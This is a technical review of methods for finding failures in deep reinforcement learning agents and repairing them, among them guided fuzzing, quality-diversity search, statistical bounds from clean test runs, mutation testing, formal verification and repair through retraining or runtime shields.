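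The imagined runs helped most in DonkeyCar. The researchers measured how well each model ranked failures above passes. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the failure rate, about 0.12. DreamTest scored 0.39 with imagined runs and 0.18 when it used the same learned representation without them. For the humanoid, the two scores were almost equal. The humanoid's configuration is a starting posture, which may largely determine whether it falls, while whether a car fails depends on how it takes each bend.

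Better predictions did not always produce a better search. In DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm with DreamTest found about 37 failures in 50 runs, but 33 were exact copies of failures from the training log. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model identified the area around each known failure so precisely that the search never left it. Ranking a fresh pool of configurations instead avoided the problem.

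Training one of DreamTest's world models took between 20 minutes and an hour, and the best results needed ten models. After training, ranking 3,000 configurations took about 30 seconds. This is worthwhile when each simulator run takes tens of seconds, but not for Cart-Pole, where runs are shorter. DreamTest also needs a step-by-step training log, which a company testing someone else's agent may not have.

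### Searching for variety

A search guided only by low returns or predicted failures tends to stay near the first weakness it finds. Quality-diversity search is designed to prevent this by keeping a good candidate for each of many kinds of behaviour. In a common version, called MAP-Elites, the tester chooses two features of a run, such as a lander's average height and sideways speed, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell keeps the worst run found with that behaviour. A new run is compared only with the run in its own cell, so the search can keep a mild failure of a new kind even when it has already found more severe failures of other kinds.

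However, different behaviours do not guarantee a wide spread of starting conditions. When *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* tried this method on Cart-Pole, the search found many failures but missed a group that began with the cart almost still near the left-hand limit. The search had concentrated on changing failures it had already found.

CureFuzz uses curiosity, a technique that agents also use to explore during training. Usually, a network learns to predict some property of each state the agent reaches. Large errors mark unfamiliar states, because the network hasn't been trained on them. Like MDPFuzz, CureFuzz combines a search for unfamiliar states with guidance from rewards. In Cart-Pole, the two methods needed similar numbers of tests to find a first failure, but CureFuzz took 68 seconds on average and MDPFuzz took 466.

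The quality-diversity search needs the states, actions and rewards of each run, while CureFuzz needs only the states and rewards. Neither needs the agent's weights.

### Starting with the hardest tasks

Returns can't guide the search for failures when every successful run earns the same amount. In one version of Cart-Pole, an agent earns 500 whenever it keeps the pole balanced for 500 steps, whether the pole nearly falls or never wobbles. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* introduces Prior Random Testing, which instead relies on the tester's knowledge of what makes the task hard.

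For each setting in the configuration, the tester specifies the most difficult values. In Cart-Pole, these are the extremes, where the cart starts far from the centre and moving fast, with the pole already leaning. In Mountain Car, they are in the middle of the range, because a car that starts at rest at the bottom of the valley has no momentum.

The method then spreads tests as evenly as it can, starting with the hard values. Suppose a setting runs from 0 to 1 and the existing tests use 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. A new test at 0.5, in the middle of the largest gap, would be 0.2 from its neighbours. A test at 1 would be 0.3 from the nearest one, so the method chooses 1 first and then 0.5. Edges tend to come first because a test there has a neighbour on only one side. If the hard values are in the middle, the method rearranges the range to put them at the edges.

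When a configuration has several settings, the method first finds the setting with the largest gap in its tested values and picks a new value inside that gap. It then keeps only the existing tests with similar values for that setting, finds the largest gap among the remaining settings, and repeats until every setting in the new test has a value. The position within each gap is partly random. A confidence parameter controls how close the new values stay to the preferred points, and at its lowest setting the position is uniformly random.

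The researchers tried this on agents that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests, and counted the tests each method needed to find its first failure. These are the averages over 20 repetitions:

| Task | Prior Random Testing | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 63 | 492 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 |

In Mountain Car, MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests, apparently not counting the 2,000 passing runs it started with. The failures lay to one side of the supposed hard region. Returns fell gradually around them, so MDPFuzz found them by following low returns. In the humanoid task, Prior Random Testing's lead over CureFuzz and the quality-diversity search was not statistically significant.

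These results show how quickly a tester can find one failure, not how many different faults a longer search would uncover. They also depend on the tester's judgement. Eniser and colleagues showed that an agent can pass a hard test and fail an easier one, and preferring hard cases does not help find such failures sooner. Spreading the tests evenly gives some protection, but the humanoid task has 47 settings, and even two values for each would make about 140 trillion combinations.

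Prior Random Testing needs the least access of these methods. It uses no training data, states or returns, so a tester can write all the tests before running the agent.

| Method | What guides the search | Information it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary states | Places where a solver had to back up | Outcomes of replayed actions |
| STARLA | Low rewards, predicted faults and uncertain actions | Q values, rewards and past episodes |
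| MDPFuzz | Sensitive starting states, falling returns and unfamiliar runs | States and returns |
| Predictor of Uesato and colleagues | Failures during training | Starting conditions and outcomes from training |
| Indago | Failures during training, and gradients of the classifier | Configurations and outcomes from training |
| DreamTest | Failures in imagined runs | Step-by-step training log |
| Quality-diversity search | Low rewards across different behaviours | States, actions and rewards |
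| CureFuzz | Unfamiliar states and low rewards | States and rewards |
| Prior Random Testing | Difficulty of the task and gaps between tests | The range and hardest values of each setting |

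## Does guided search beat random testing, and what does a clean test run show?

Guided search usually finds more failures than random testing on the same budget, though some published methods do worse than random testing. A clean test run, one with no failures, puts an upper limit on how often the agent plausibly fails, but only if the tester drew the tests at random from the situations the agent will meet.

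### A replication of MDPFuzz

MDPFuzz uses a density estimate to keep starting states that lead to unfamiliar runs, and Pang and colleagues reported that it found more failures with this estimate than without it. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, checked this and found several bugs in the original code. In the game where agents must reach landmarks, the stored starting states changed during the run, so the pool of seeds filled with final states. In BipedalWalker, about 20% of mutations changed nothing.

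The comparison may also have been unfair. The published code contained a version without density guidance for only one task, and that version still calculated the densities before ignoring them. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that Pang and colleagues ran their comparisons this way, which would have slowed the simpler fuzzer.

With the bugs fixed and both fuzzers given equal time, the simpler one found more failures than MDPFuzz in three of four tasks. In those three, it needed less than six hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in twelve. The exception was CARLA, where each run takes so long that calculating densities adds relatively little time.

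Mazouni and Gotlieb then reimplemented both fuzzers and gave each method 5,000 tests, so that speed no longer mattered. The simpler fuzzer found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in all seven tasks, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Changing the estimate's settings did not put MDPFuzz ahead. Both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven tasks, so the rest of the guidance, which follows sensitive starting states and falling returns, seems to help.

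On the seventh task, Lunar Lander, all three methods did equally well. It was also the hardest task to test, with a failure rate of about 0.5%. Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the agent from four million evenly spaced starting conditions and found that the failures were clustered. This should have suited a fuzzer, and they don't explain why all three methods did equally well.

Results are mixed for agents that fail even less often. In the Cart-Pole experiment in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, where returns don't help guide a search, random testing needed 492 tests on average to find a first failure, compared with 1,617 for quality-diversity search and 2,341 for MDPFuzz. In Mountain Car, where returns do help, MDPFuzz needed less than a twentieth as many tests as random testing.

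### Running more tests or choosing better ones

Kang and colleagues gave six methods 12 hours each in three environments and repeated everything five times. They used an updated version of MDPFuzz because of the replication's findings. The other methods included G-Model, which produces test configurations with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, and SeqDivFuzz, which stops a run early if it looks too much like previous ones.

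The table gives the average number of distinct failures, with the percentage of tests that produced one in brackets.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz, updated | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
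| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |

MDPFuzz found the most failures in every environment. Random testing came second in the two simpler environments, ahead of four methods designed to improve on it.

The number of failures a method finds is the number of tests it runs multiplied by the share that fail. In BipedalWalker, quality-diversity search had the highest failure share, three times that of random testing, but it found slightly fewer failures because it ran only 132,000 tests to random testing's 445,000. MDPFuzz had a lower failure share than quality-diversity search but found the most failures because it ran 359,000 tests. SeqDivFuzz had a slightly lower failure share than random testing, but it found far fewer failures almost entirely because it ran only 7,413 tests, one-sixtieth as many.

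Some totals are low because the search stopped early. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds aggressively, and both ran out within four hours in MountainCar and eight hours in BipedalWalker. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures in every BipedalWalker run, the same as the number of seeds it started with, so it probably discards each seed after one failure.

In CARLA, a random test took about 18 seconds, compared with a tenth of a second in BipedalWalker. Simulation took most of the time for all six methods, so each ran roughly 2,000 tests and the choice of tests mattered more. But MDPFuzz's lead is less certain here because the standard deviation of its failure count was 55% of the average. Guidance is probably worth the extra time when runs are slow. When they are fast, a tester should at least check that a guided method beats random testing in the same time.

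### Many failures, few kinds

These totals count two failures as distinct if either the starting state or the path differs, so a method can score highly by finding one weakness thousands of times. Kang and colleagues therefore also grouped the failures by behaviour. In CARLA, MDPFuzz's 291 failures fell into only two groups, the fewest of any method. Random testing's 157 fell into about six, and G-Model's 188 into about ten.

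The trade-off was much weaker in BipedalWalker, where MDPFuzz averaged 13 groups and random testing about 16. SeqDivFuzz's failures there came from about eight groups of starting configurations but showed only two groups of behaviour, so varying the tests doesn't guarantee a variety of failures.

Such counts depend on how many groups the researchers choose, so Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with every number from 2 to 40. DreamTest, which predicts failures from imagined runs, covered the most groups in most of their comparisons, but not when they paired it with a genetic algorithm in DonkeyCar.

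Kang and colleagues also found that the starting states that led to failures barely overlapped between methods. They conclude that the methods explore different regions and recommend combining them. They may be right, but the lack of overlap is weak evidence. A starting state in BipedalWalker is a list of 15 continuous numbers, so even two runs of random testing would hardly ever produce the same one.

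The replication allows a better comparison because Mazouni and Gotlieb plotted the failures by similarity. In four of their seven tasks, the fuzzers and random testing found failures with a similar spread. In CARLA and the landmark game, random testing found a wide range of failures, while the fuzzers concentrated on clusters that random testing had covered less well, so combining the methods would probably help in those two tasks.

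### Outdated labels and repeated failures

Xu and colleagues identify two further problems in earlier evaluations of methods that learn from the training log. The first is that the agent kept learning after each outcome was logged, so the log may not match how the final agent behaves. When they reran logged configurations with the final agent, the outcome changed for 2.0% of them in parking, 7.9% for the humanoid and 10.0% in DonkeyCar.

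Most logged configurations were passes, so the 2.0% understates how much the failure labels changed. Of roughly 118 recorded parking failures, 71 (about 60%) now passed. An evaluation based on the log would therefore credit a predictor for many failures the final agent no longer has. Not every change reflects learning, however. For the humanoid, 439 failures became passes and 406 passes became failures, and chance in the simulator may explain part of both. The main result held under the new labels, with DreamTest still having the highest average score in all three tasks.

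The second problem is that some searches start from logged failures and may return them, as DreamTest's genetic algorithm mostly did in DonkeyCar. Xu and colleagues exclude these repeats, but they count a failure as new if its configuration differs from every logged failure after rounding to four decimal places. This rule is generous because changing a road by one part in a thousand could make an old failure count as new.

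Learning from the log helped a great deal when simulator runs were scarce, even with repeats excluded. With 50 runs, DreamTest's best searches found between 12 and 22 new failures, while random testing and MDPFuzz found fewer than one in parking and DonkeyCar and at most four for the humanoid. Fifty runs are probably too few for MDPFuzz to build a useful pool of seeds, so this result doesn't contradict its success over 12 hours.

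### What no failures would mean

Suppose an agent passes every test. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3%, because an agent with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of sets of 1,000 runs. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean runs. At the speeds Kang and colleagues achieved with random testing, those runs would take about 50 minutes in BipedalWalker and more than six days in CARLA.

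The runs must be independent. A thousand runs from the same ten starting states don't count as a thousand independent runs, and neither do runs that hold fixed something that would normally vary at random. Mazouni and Gotlieb used the same landscape in all their Lunar Lander tests so that others could reproduce the results. Finding no failures in such tests would put an upper bound on the failure rate for that landscape only.

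Developers can also undermine the bound by testing until they get a clean result. Suppose a developer keeps adjusting an agent and runs 1,000 tests on each version, but every version still fails in 0.3% of runs. Each batch of tests has a 5% chance of being clean, so after ten versions there is a 40% chance of at least one clean batch.

Most importantly, each situation must come up as often in testing as it will in use. For example, a car might fail on 2% of night drives and never by day. If only 1% of test drives are at night, the failure rate in testing is 0.02%, and 1,000 test drives will all be free of failures about 82% of the time. If half of the drives in use are at night, the car will fail on 1% of all drives, over three times the supposed upper bound.

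A guided search breaks this condition by design, because it concentrates on some configurations and neglects others. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a Mountain Car agent failed 56 times in 100,000 random tests. The guided search G-Model also had up to 100,000 tests to find a failure, and it found none in 19 of 20 attempts. Its tests covered very little of the range, while the failures lay near the middle. Applying the rule of three to one of those clean searches would have put the failure rate below 0.003%, when it was about 0.056%.

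Testers can correct for a biased choice of tests if they know how likely each configuration was to be chosen in testing and how likely it is to occur in use. They do this by giving more weight to results from configurations the search chose too rarely. But many searches don't provide these probabilities, and the correction can't account for configurations the search had no chance of choosing.

### Planting faults to grade the tests

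A clean result from a guided search is more convincing if the same tests have caught known faults. Mutation testing plants faults in copies of a program, called mutants, and counts how many the tests detect. In *muPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) adapted this method to reinforcement learning. They studied 2,787 posts and code records about developers' mistakes and derived 15 ways to plant similar faults. Their tool implements eight of these, including changing the discount factor and cutting training short.

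It plants the fault before training, so each mutant is a newly trained agent. The procedure is:

1. Train ten normal agents, and ten mutants with the same random seeds.
2. Run each normal agent and its matching mutant on the test configurations, and count the failures.
3. Count the mutant as detected if it fails more often and the difference is statistically significant.
4. Leave out planted faults that make no detectable difference even on the training configurations, and those so severe that any test would catch them.

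The researchers compared a deliberately weak set of tests, the 50 easiest of 200 random configurations, with a strong set of 100 tests chosen by a failure predictor. For a parking agent, the weak tests detected 20% of mutants on average and the strong tests detected 95%. For one humanoid agent, the strong tests detected only 17%. A clean result from the humanoid tests would therefore be poor evidence that the developers had made none of the kinds of mistakes the mutants represent.

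The comparison slightly favours the strong tests because there were twice as many of them, which makes a significant difference easier to reach. It also doesn't show that guided tests beat random ones, because the weak tests were easier than random tests would be.

A bigger limitation is that the method can't grade tests for rare failures. If the normal agent passes all 100 tests, a mutant must fail at least six for the difference to be significant on the usual two-sided statistical test. A planted fault that causes one failure in 10,000 runs would go unnoticed, and the tool would normally discard it in step 4.

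### Proving that an agent is safe

Formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given range, including inputs that random testing would almost never draw. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The range covers all the sensor readings the robot might get there, allowing for noise, and the network must never score "forward" above both "left" and "right".

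Many verifiers calculate limits on each layer's output from the limits on its input. The true output always falls within these limits, but they are often too wide. Suppose two neurons each pass on the same input x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The true output is always 0, but a simple verifier that treats the neurons separately gives a range of −1 to 1, so it cannot prove that the output stays below 0.6.

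The verifier can then split the range in two. The output limits are −0.5 and 0.5 both for x between 0 and 0.5 and for x between 0.5 and 1, so the requirement is proved. But halving the range of each of 30 inputs produces about a billion pieces to check. Better verifiers track how neurons depend on one another and choose carefully where to split, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially.

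Proofs about single decisions are now fairly practical. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports that the best tools check many pieces at once on graphics processors and can handle large networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) recommends one such tool for neural controllers, partly because it scales much better. An annual competition compares verifiers on speed and scale. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest round.

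A safe choice at every step doesn't guarantee a safe run, because a robot that never drives straight at an obstacle may still steer into a corner it can't leave. To rule this out, the verifier must track every state the robot could reach, step by step, using a model of how the world responds. The limits on those states are calculated from the previous step's limits, so they tend to widen. Marzari and colleagues note that the results become more conservative as the run gets longer.

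Akinwande and colleagues write that current solvers cannot handle the network sizes and physics found in autonomous systems. Some solvers turn the network and the physics into one large optimisation problem, which becomes too slow for large networks. Others carry a set of possible states forward and lose too much precision. Akinwande and colleagues' method tightens the limits on the network and the physics together, and they report significant improvements over earlier tools. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, also describe exact verification as hard to scale. They instead train the controller together with a mathematical certificate of its behaviour, but this approach is little help for checking an existing agent.

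Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that bound the probability of an unsafe action within a range of inputs, without showing that every input is safe. These methods scale better, but many still cover only one decision at a time.

Any proof about a whole run also depends on its model of the environment, so a proof that assumes a dry road does not cover a wet one.

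## How can a faulty agent be repaired?

A failing test shows that an agent went wrong, but not which action would have been right or which weights to change. A repair method therefore needs a source of better behaviour, such as safe example runs, a penalty for the mistake or a second controller. It also has to correct the mistake without disrupting the agent's other behaviour. Most methods retrain the network, but some leave its weights unchanged and override its actions while it runs.

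### Training on safe examples

Tappler and colleagues get their tests and their safe examples from the solver's search. The tests start at boundary states, and the examples are the successful runs from 5,000 episodes of the genetic algorithm. During each test, the agent takes a random action 1% of the time, so it needs some margin for error to pass.

The repair works like this:

1. List the states where the agent failed its tests.
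2. From the successful runs, take every experience close to one of those states. In Super Mario Bros., "close" means within roughly the distance Mario covers during one test.
3. Store these experiences in a buffer that the program never empties. Run the faulty agent to fill a second buffer with its ordinary behaviour.
4. Train on batches of 32 experiences. At first they all come from the agent's own runs, and the share of safe examples then rises steadily to a half.
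5. Let the agent play another 5,000 episodes while training on half-and-half batches.
6. Test again. If any tests fail, add the new failures to the list and repeat.

Step 4 is gradual because a sudden change in the training data could damage behaviour that already works.

For the safe examples, the program also adds a penalty unless the demonstrated action has the highest Q value by a set margin. Suppose the agent is in front of a pit and gives running a Q value of 5.0 and jumping 4.8, but the demonstrated action is to jump. With a margin of 0.5, the penalty is 5.0 + 0.5 − 4.8 = 0.7. It reaches zero only when the Q value of jumping is at least 0.5 higher than that of running. For repairs, the researchers initially gave this penalty a tenth of its usual weight so that the policy would change less.

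They report repairs on two Mario levels, each repeated five times from one original agent. For comparison, they trained the same agent for 15,000 more episodes, which used the same resources as two rounds of repair and the search for examples. The extra training did not make the agent safer on either level, and on Level 4 it seems to have made the agent less safe, although the reward penalises losing a life.

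Level 3 has many pits, and the original agent had never learned to play it well. After the first repair, the agent passed nearly all its tests but still earned little reward, because it now failed at a point that no test covered. The researchers used episode lengths to find that point and added safe examples from around it. They also restored the margin penalty to its full weight and trained the agent for longer on the stored experiences. After the second repair, the agent earned more reward than agents trained with safe examples from the beginning, and it still passed nearly all its tests.

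On Level 4, the original agent earned a good reward. The first repair fixed most of the tests the agent had failed but created faults elsewhere, so the agent became less safe overall and its reward became unstable. The second repair used both the old and new failures and fixed most of them, but the agent still failed one test in three of the five runs.

These results show that repair can work where more of the same training does not. The extra training didn't use the safe examples, so the results don't establish whether repair is better than training a new agent with them. Tappler and colleagues trained new agents with these examples, but compared them with the repaired agents only on reward, not on safety.

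In Minigrid, an agent had to cross three rooms with doors and lava. After it was repaired, 0.62% of tests failed and it reached the goal in fewer steps, while extra training improved neither result. It is unclear how much safer the agent became, because the reported failure rate before the repair is 16%, but the axis of the accompanying chart ends at 3%. The repair removed about 61% of the failures if 16% is a typo for 1.6%, and about 96% if it is correct.

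Training a policy only on repairs can create new faults, according to *AeroRSI* (2026), which describes a training method for drones that follow instructions in ordinary language. The policy repeats patterns from the repairs, such as frequent turns, during the rest of the flight. The method therefore mixes the repairs with examples of what the current policy does where it needs no repair. From the second round on, it also reuses some repairs from the previous round so that the policy doesn't forget them. It adds no separate penalty for the original action, which is often only slightly worse than the repair and may be right in many other states.

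If a program can't solve the task by search, people can supply safe examples instead. One of the Mario researchers recorded 50 successful runs of each level by hand. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) gives this job to an AI agent, which writes a program to rescue a robot from states where its policy has failed. In one case, the robot's gripper misses a bowl, and the program realigns the gripper, grasps the bowl and lifts it. The AI agent tries each program on a few failures, revises it if it doesn't work, and then tests it on more starting states. The successful runs can serve as training examples.

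### Penalising the mistake

Carmel and Katz change the reward instead. Their main example is Aurora, the network controller that sometimes slows down when there is spare capacity. At each step, Aurora receives three measurements for each of the last ten steps: how the delay is changing, how it compares with the minimum delay, and the ratio of packets sent to packets received. It outputs one number, positive to send faster and negative to send more slowly.

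To repair a faulty agent, people label some of its actions as desirable or undesirable, and a decision tree learns to tell them apart. The agent then trains again, with a lower reward whenever the tree classifies its action as undesirable.

For Aurora, an action counted as undesirable if the delay was very low, all ten packet ratios were below 1.2, and Aurora still slowed its sending. The researchers used about 11,000 undesirable and 11,000 desirable actions recorded during the original training. They limited the tree to quantities an engineer could interpret, such as a single ratio, the difference between two ratios, or an average of neighbouring ones. One branch of the tree accepts any action that speeds up sending. Another rejects slowing down when several ratios are below 1.195 and one average is below 1.2.

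When the tree rejects an action, the program changes the reward r using a number α between 0 and 1:

r′ = αr if r ≥ 0

r′ = r/α if r < 0

With α = 0.5, a reward of 10 becomes 5 and a reward of −10 becomes −20. A reward of zero doesn't change, so the method adds no penalty for a mistake on that step.

The researchers tried several values of α on Aurora, a traffic-light controller and an agent that plays Snake.

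| Agent | Undesirable behaviour | Reduction | Effect on reward | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Slowing down on a clear network | About 60% | No loss, and sometimes a gain | Up to 38% |
| Traffic lights | Giving green to empty lanes while others are jammed | 89.4% | A gain | About 11% per episode, and more episodes for small α |
| Snake | Turning away from the apple with no obstacle nearby | About 93% | A loss of about 1.5% | About 1% |

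Smaller values of α generally removed more of the bad behaviour but could also hurt performance. Carmel and Katz recommend training agents with several values and choosing among them. They suggest that Aurora improved least because its fault was so common in the original agent.

The reductions refer to this share of the agent's actions:

undesirable / (desirable + undesirable)

If 10% of a Snake agent's moves were undesirable at first, a 93% reduction would leave 0.7%, or about seven in a game of 1,000 moves. The researchers don't specify whether they counted undesirable moves with their original criterion or with the decision tree. If they used the tree, the agent may have learned to make mistakes that the tree doesn't detect.

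The method's main attraction is that an engineer can point out bad actions without having to define them. These experiments don't test that advantage, because the researchers labelled the actions with criteria they had already written. For Aurora, the tree largely reproduced the threshold of 1.2 used to label the actions. An engineer labelling actions one by one would make some mistakes, and the tree might learn those too.

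The researchers also appear to have retrained each agent from scratch. The method is therefore closer to designing a better reward than to repairing an existing agent, and it does less to preserve behaviour that already worked.

### Repairing the agent and its safety critic together

The decision tree evaluates one action at a time, so it is poorly suited to failures caused many steps earlier. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) proposes evaluating the whole run with a safety critic, a second network that predicts how close the agent will come to danger if it continues from a given state.

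The designer first chooses a function c(s) that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The critic learns to predict its lowest value over the run:

V(s₀) = min c(sₜ) over t = 0, …, T

Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from any obstacle, and c is its distance to the nearest obstacle minus 2. If the distances during a run are 10, 6, 1 and 3 metres, the values of c are 8, 4, −1 and 1. The lowest value is −1, so the run is unsafe even though the car finishes at a safe distance.

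A starting state from which the agent fails is called a counterexample. The repair is a loop:

1. Search for counterexamples.
2. Train the critic until it gives a negative value to every known counterexample from which the agent still fails.
3. Train the agent to earn the highest return it can while keeping the critic's value at zero or more for every known counterexample.
4. Run the agent from the counterexamples. If it still fails from any of them, go back to step 2.
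5. Search for new counterexamples, add them to the old ones, and repeat from step 2 until the agent is safe from all of them.

With the critic, the program does not have to simulate a full run every time it adjusts the agent's weights. It also avoids calculating how a change in the weights affects a whole run, which involves applying the policy once per step and can produce enormous gradients. But the critic can be wrong too. If it rates a dangerous start as safe, step 3 has nothing to correct, so the loop has to repair both networks.

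If the search in steps 1 and 5 is a complete verifier, which finds a counterexample whenever one exists, the agent is safe from every starting state when the loop ends. However, the loop may never end. For example, the critic may learn the new agent's failures but forget the old agent's, so that the agent returns to its original weights and the cycle repeats. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data to prevent this. They report no experiments, so it is unknown whether the loop usually ends or how much reward the agent loses. The method also assumes that taking the same action in the same state always has the same result.

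Learned predictions of danger can also replace further trial and error when it would put people at risk, as with a robotic prosthesis. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) first trains a policy to imitate example behaviour, then adjusts the policy's weights to reduce the safety violations forecast by predictive models. The whole repair can happen offline, but errors in the predictive models could lead to the wrong adjustments.

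### Learning from a guard's corrections

A safety controller that corrects an agent at runtime can also provide examples for repairing it. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) pairs a vehicle's trained policy with a safety controller that uses a model of the vehicle's motion to look several steps ahead. The vehicle takes the policy's action if that action leaves a safe way to continue. Otherwise, the controller substitutes another action.

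In CARLA, the controller's calculations took 0.39 seconds on average, but the car needed a new action every 0.03 seconds. The neural network took only 0.0003 seconds. If the network learned from the guard how to drive safely by itself, the car could therefore choose safe actions quickly enough.

In the simpler of two repairs, the policy learns to copy everything the guarded agent does, and the process repeats until the controller no longer intervenes. However, the policy also copies any awkward driving that results from control passing back and forth between it and the controller.

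The other repair begins with the safe runs that the simple repair produces. It moves each run as close as it can to what the original policy π₀ would have done:

minimise the sum over t of ‖π(xₜ) − π₀(xₜ)‖², with every state xₜ safe

The policy then trains on the adjusted runs, and the process repeats until the two policies stop getting closer. Zhou and colleagues call this minimally deviating repair.

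Simple repair and minimally deviating repair were both tested on a Mountain Car agent that reached the top too fast. The original agent took 83.8 steps on average and broke the speed limit in every plotted run. After simple repair, the agent met the limit but took 89.3 steps. After minimally deviating repair, it met the limit in 84.9 steps, only about one more than the original.

In CARLA, a car drove around a roundabout with a frictionless patch of road. If the car skidded out of its lane, it had to return within five seconds, which the original policy failed to do.

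| Driver on the slippery road | Average distance from the middle of the lane | Lowest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 1.7 m | 5.2 m/s |
| Original policy with safety controller | 0.81 m | 1.2 m/s |
| Simple repair | 1.1 m | 2.4 m/s |
| Minimally deviating repair | 0.63 m | 5.2 m/s |

The researchers then removed the slippery patch. The policy from the simple repair still steered inwards where the patch had been and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane. This was a regression fault, because the original policy had driven that stretch correctly. The policy from the minimally deviating repair stayed in its lane.

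The comparison is good evidence for staying close to the original policy, but it covers only one roundabout and one kind of hazard. The CARLA policy learned from recordings of human driving rather than by reinforcement learning, unlike the Mountain Car policy.

### Changing the policy only where it fails

Even careful retraining can change the network's output in any state. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues avoid this in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) by using a controller that divides the possible states into a finite number of cells and takes the same action throughout each cell. Training uses gradients, as for an ordinary network, but the result is equivalent to a circuit of lookup tables. A repair can change the action in one cell without changing it in any other.

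Finding the right cell is difficult because the action to change may come well before the crash. Suppose a car can lower its speed by 1 metre per step before each move, and a faulty controller never brakes. The car is 4 metres from a wall and moving at 3 metres per step. If it doesn't brake now, it will be 1 metre from the wall at the same speed, and even if it brakes then, it will move 2 metres and hit the wall. If it brakes immediately and keeps braking, it stops 1 metre short.

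The repair method, ReachECO, finds the place to intervene by working backwards:

1. It calculates which states the controller could reach, step by step, until some of them lead to a crash.
2. It looks for another action that would be safe there. At 1 metre from the wall, there is none.
3. It goes back one step, to 4 metres from the wall, and looks for actions that stay safe for two steps. Braking does.
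4. It changes the action in that cell and checks the controller again from the earliest step that the change affects.

Preventing two failures may require different actions in the same cell. The method then has to find a set of changes that prevents both, which may mean changing actions earlier in the run. If it finds none, it reports the result as unknown.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops, and that any controller it certifies is safe for the period checked, provided the model covers everything the real system can do. They used it to repair unsafe controllers on three tasks, ACC, Docking2D and Car2D. These tasks involve few measurements, and the approach gets much harder as the number grows. With ten intervals per measurement, three measurements give 1,000 cells, while 15 give a thousand trillion. The method also can't be applied directly to an ordinary neural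 network, which has no such cells.

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, add a correction to an existing driving policy and freeze its original weights. They first estimate where the original policy would stay safe indefinitely. Outside that region, they look for states from which a corrected policy could bring the car safely back. The edited policy is

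π_r(s) = π(s) + g(s) δ(s)

where π is the original policy, δ is a learned correction, and g is a gate. The gate is 1 in states that need a correction and can benefit from one. Where the original policy is safe, the gate is 0 and the car does exactly what it did before.

During training, the correction receives a score of βᵏ if it returns the car to the safe region after k steps, with β between 0 and 1, and 0 if the car becomes unsafe first. With β = 0.9, returning in three steps scores 0.73 and returning in ten scores 0.35, so the correction learns to bring the car back quickly.

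In 1,708 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of real urban driving logs, editing the policy reduced safety incidents by 48% and largely preserved its driving performance. The edited policy is safe in theory whenever the car stays within the two regions, but neural networks estimate both regions, so the gate may open too late or stay shut when a correction is needed. Some of the remaining incidents may also have begun in states where no correction could have prevented them.

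### Overriding actions while the agent runs

A guard is useful when nobody can change the policy or there is no time to retrain it. The best-known kind is a shield, which checks each action against a rule and replaces any that break it. *MORTAR* (2024) describes earlier shields that also worked during training, and a safety layer that uses a simple linear model of the system to correct the policy's output. Its own method corrects potentially dangerous actions as the agent runs, without retraining it.

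A shield has to check more than one step ahead. In the example with the wall, a shield that blocked only actions leading straight to a crash would intervene only 1 metre from the wall, when no safe action was left. Checking further ahead requires a model of the environment, and the shield's reliability depends on how accurate that model is.

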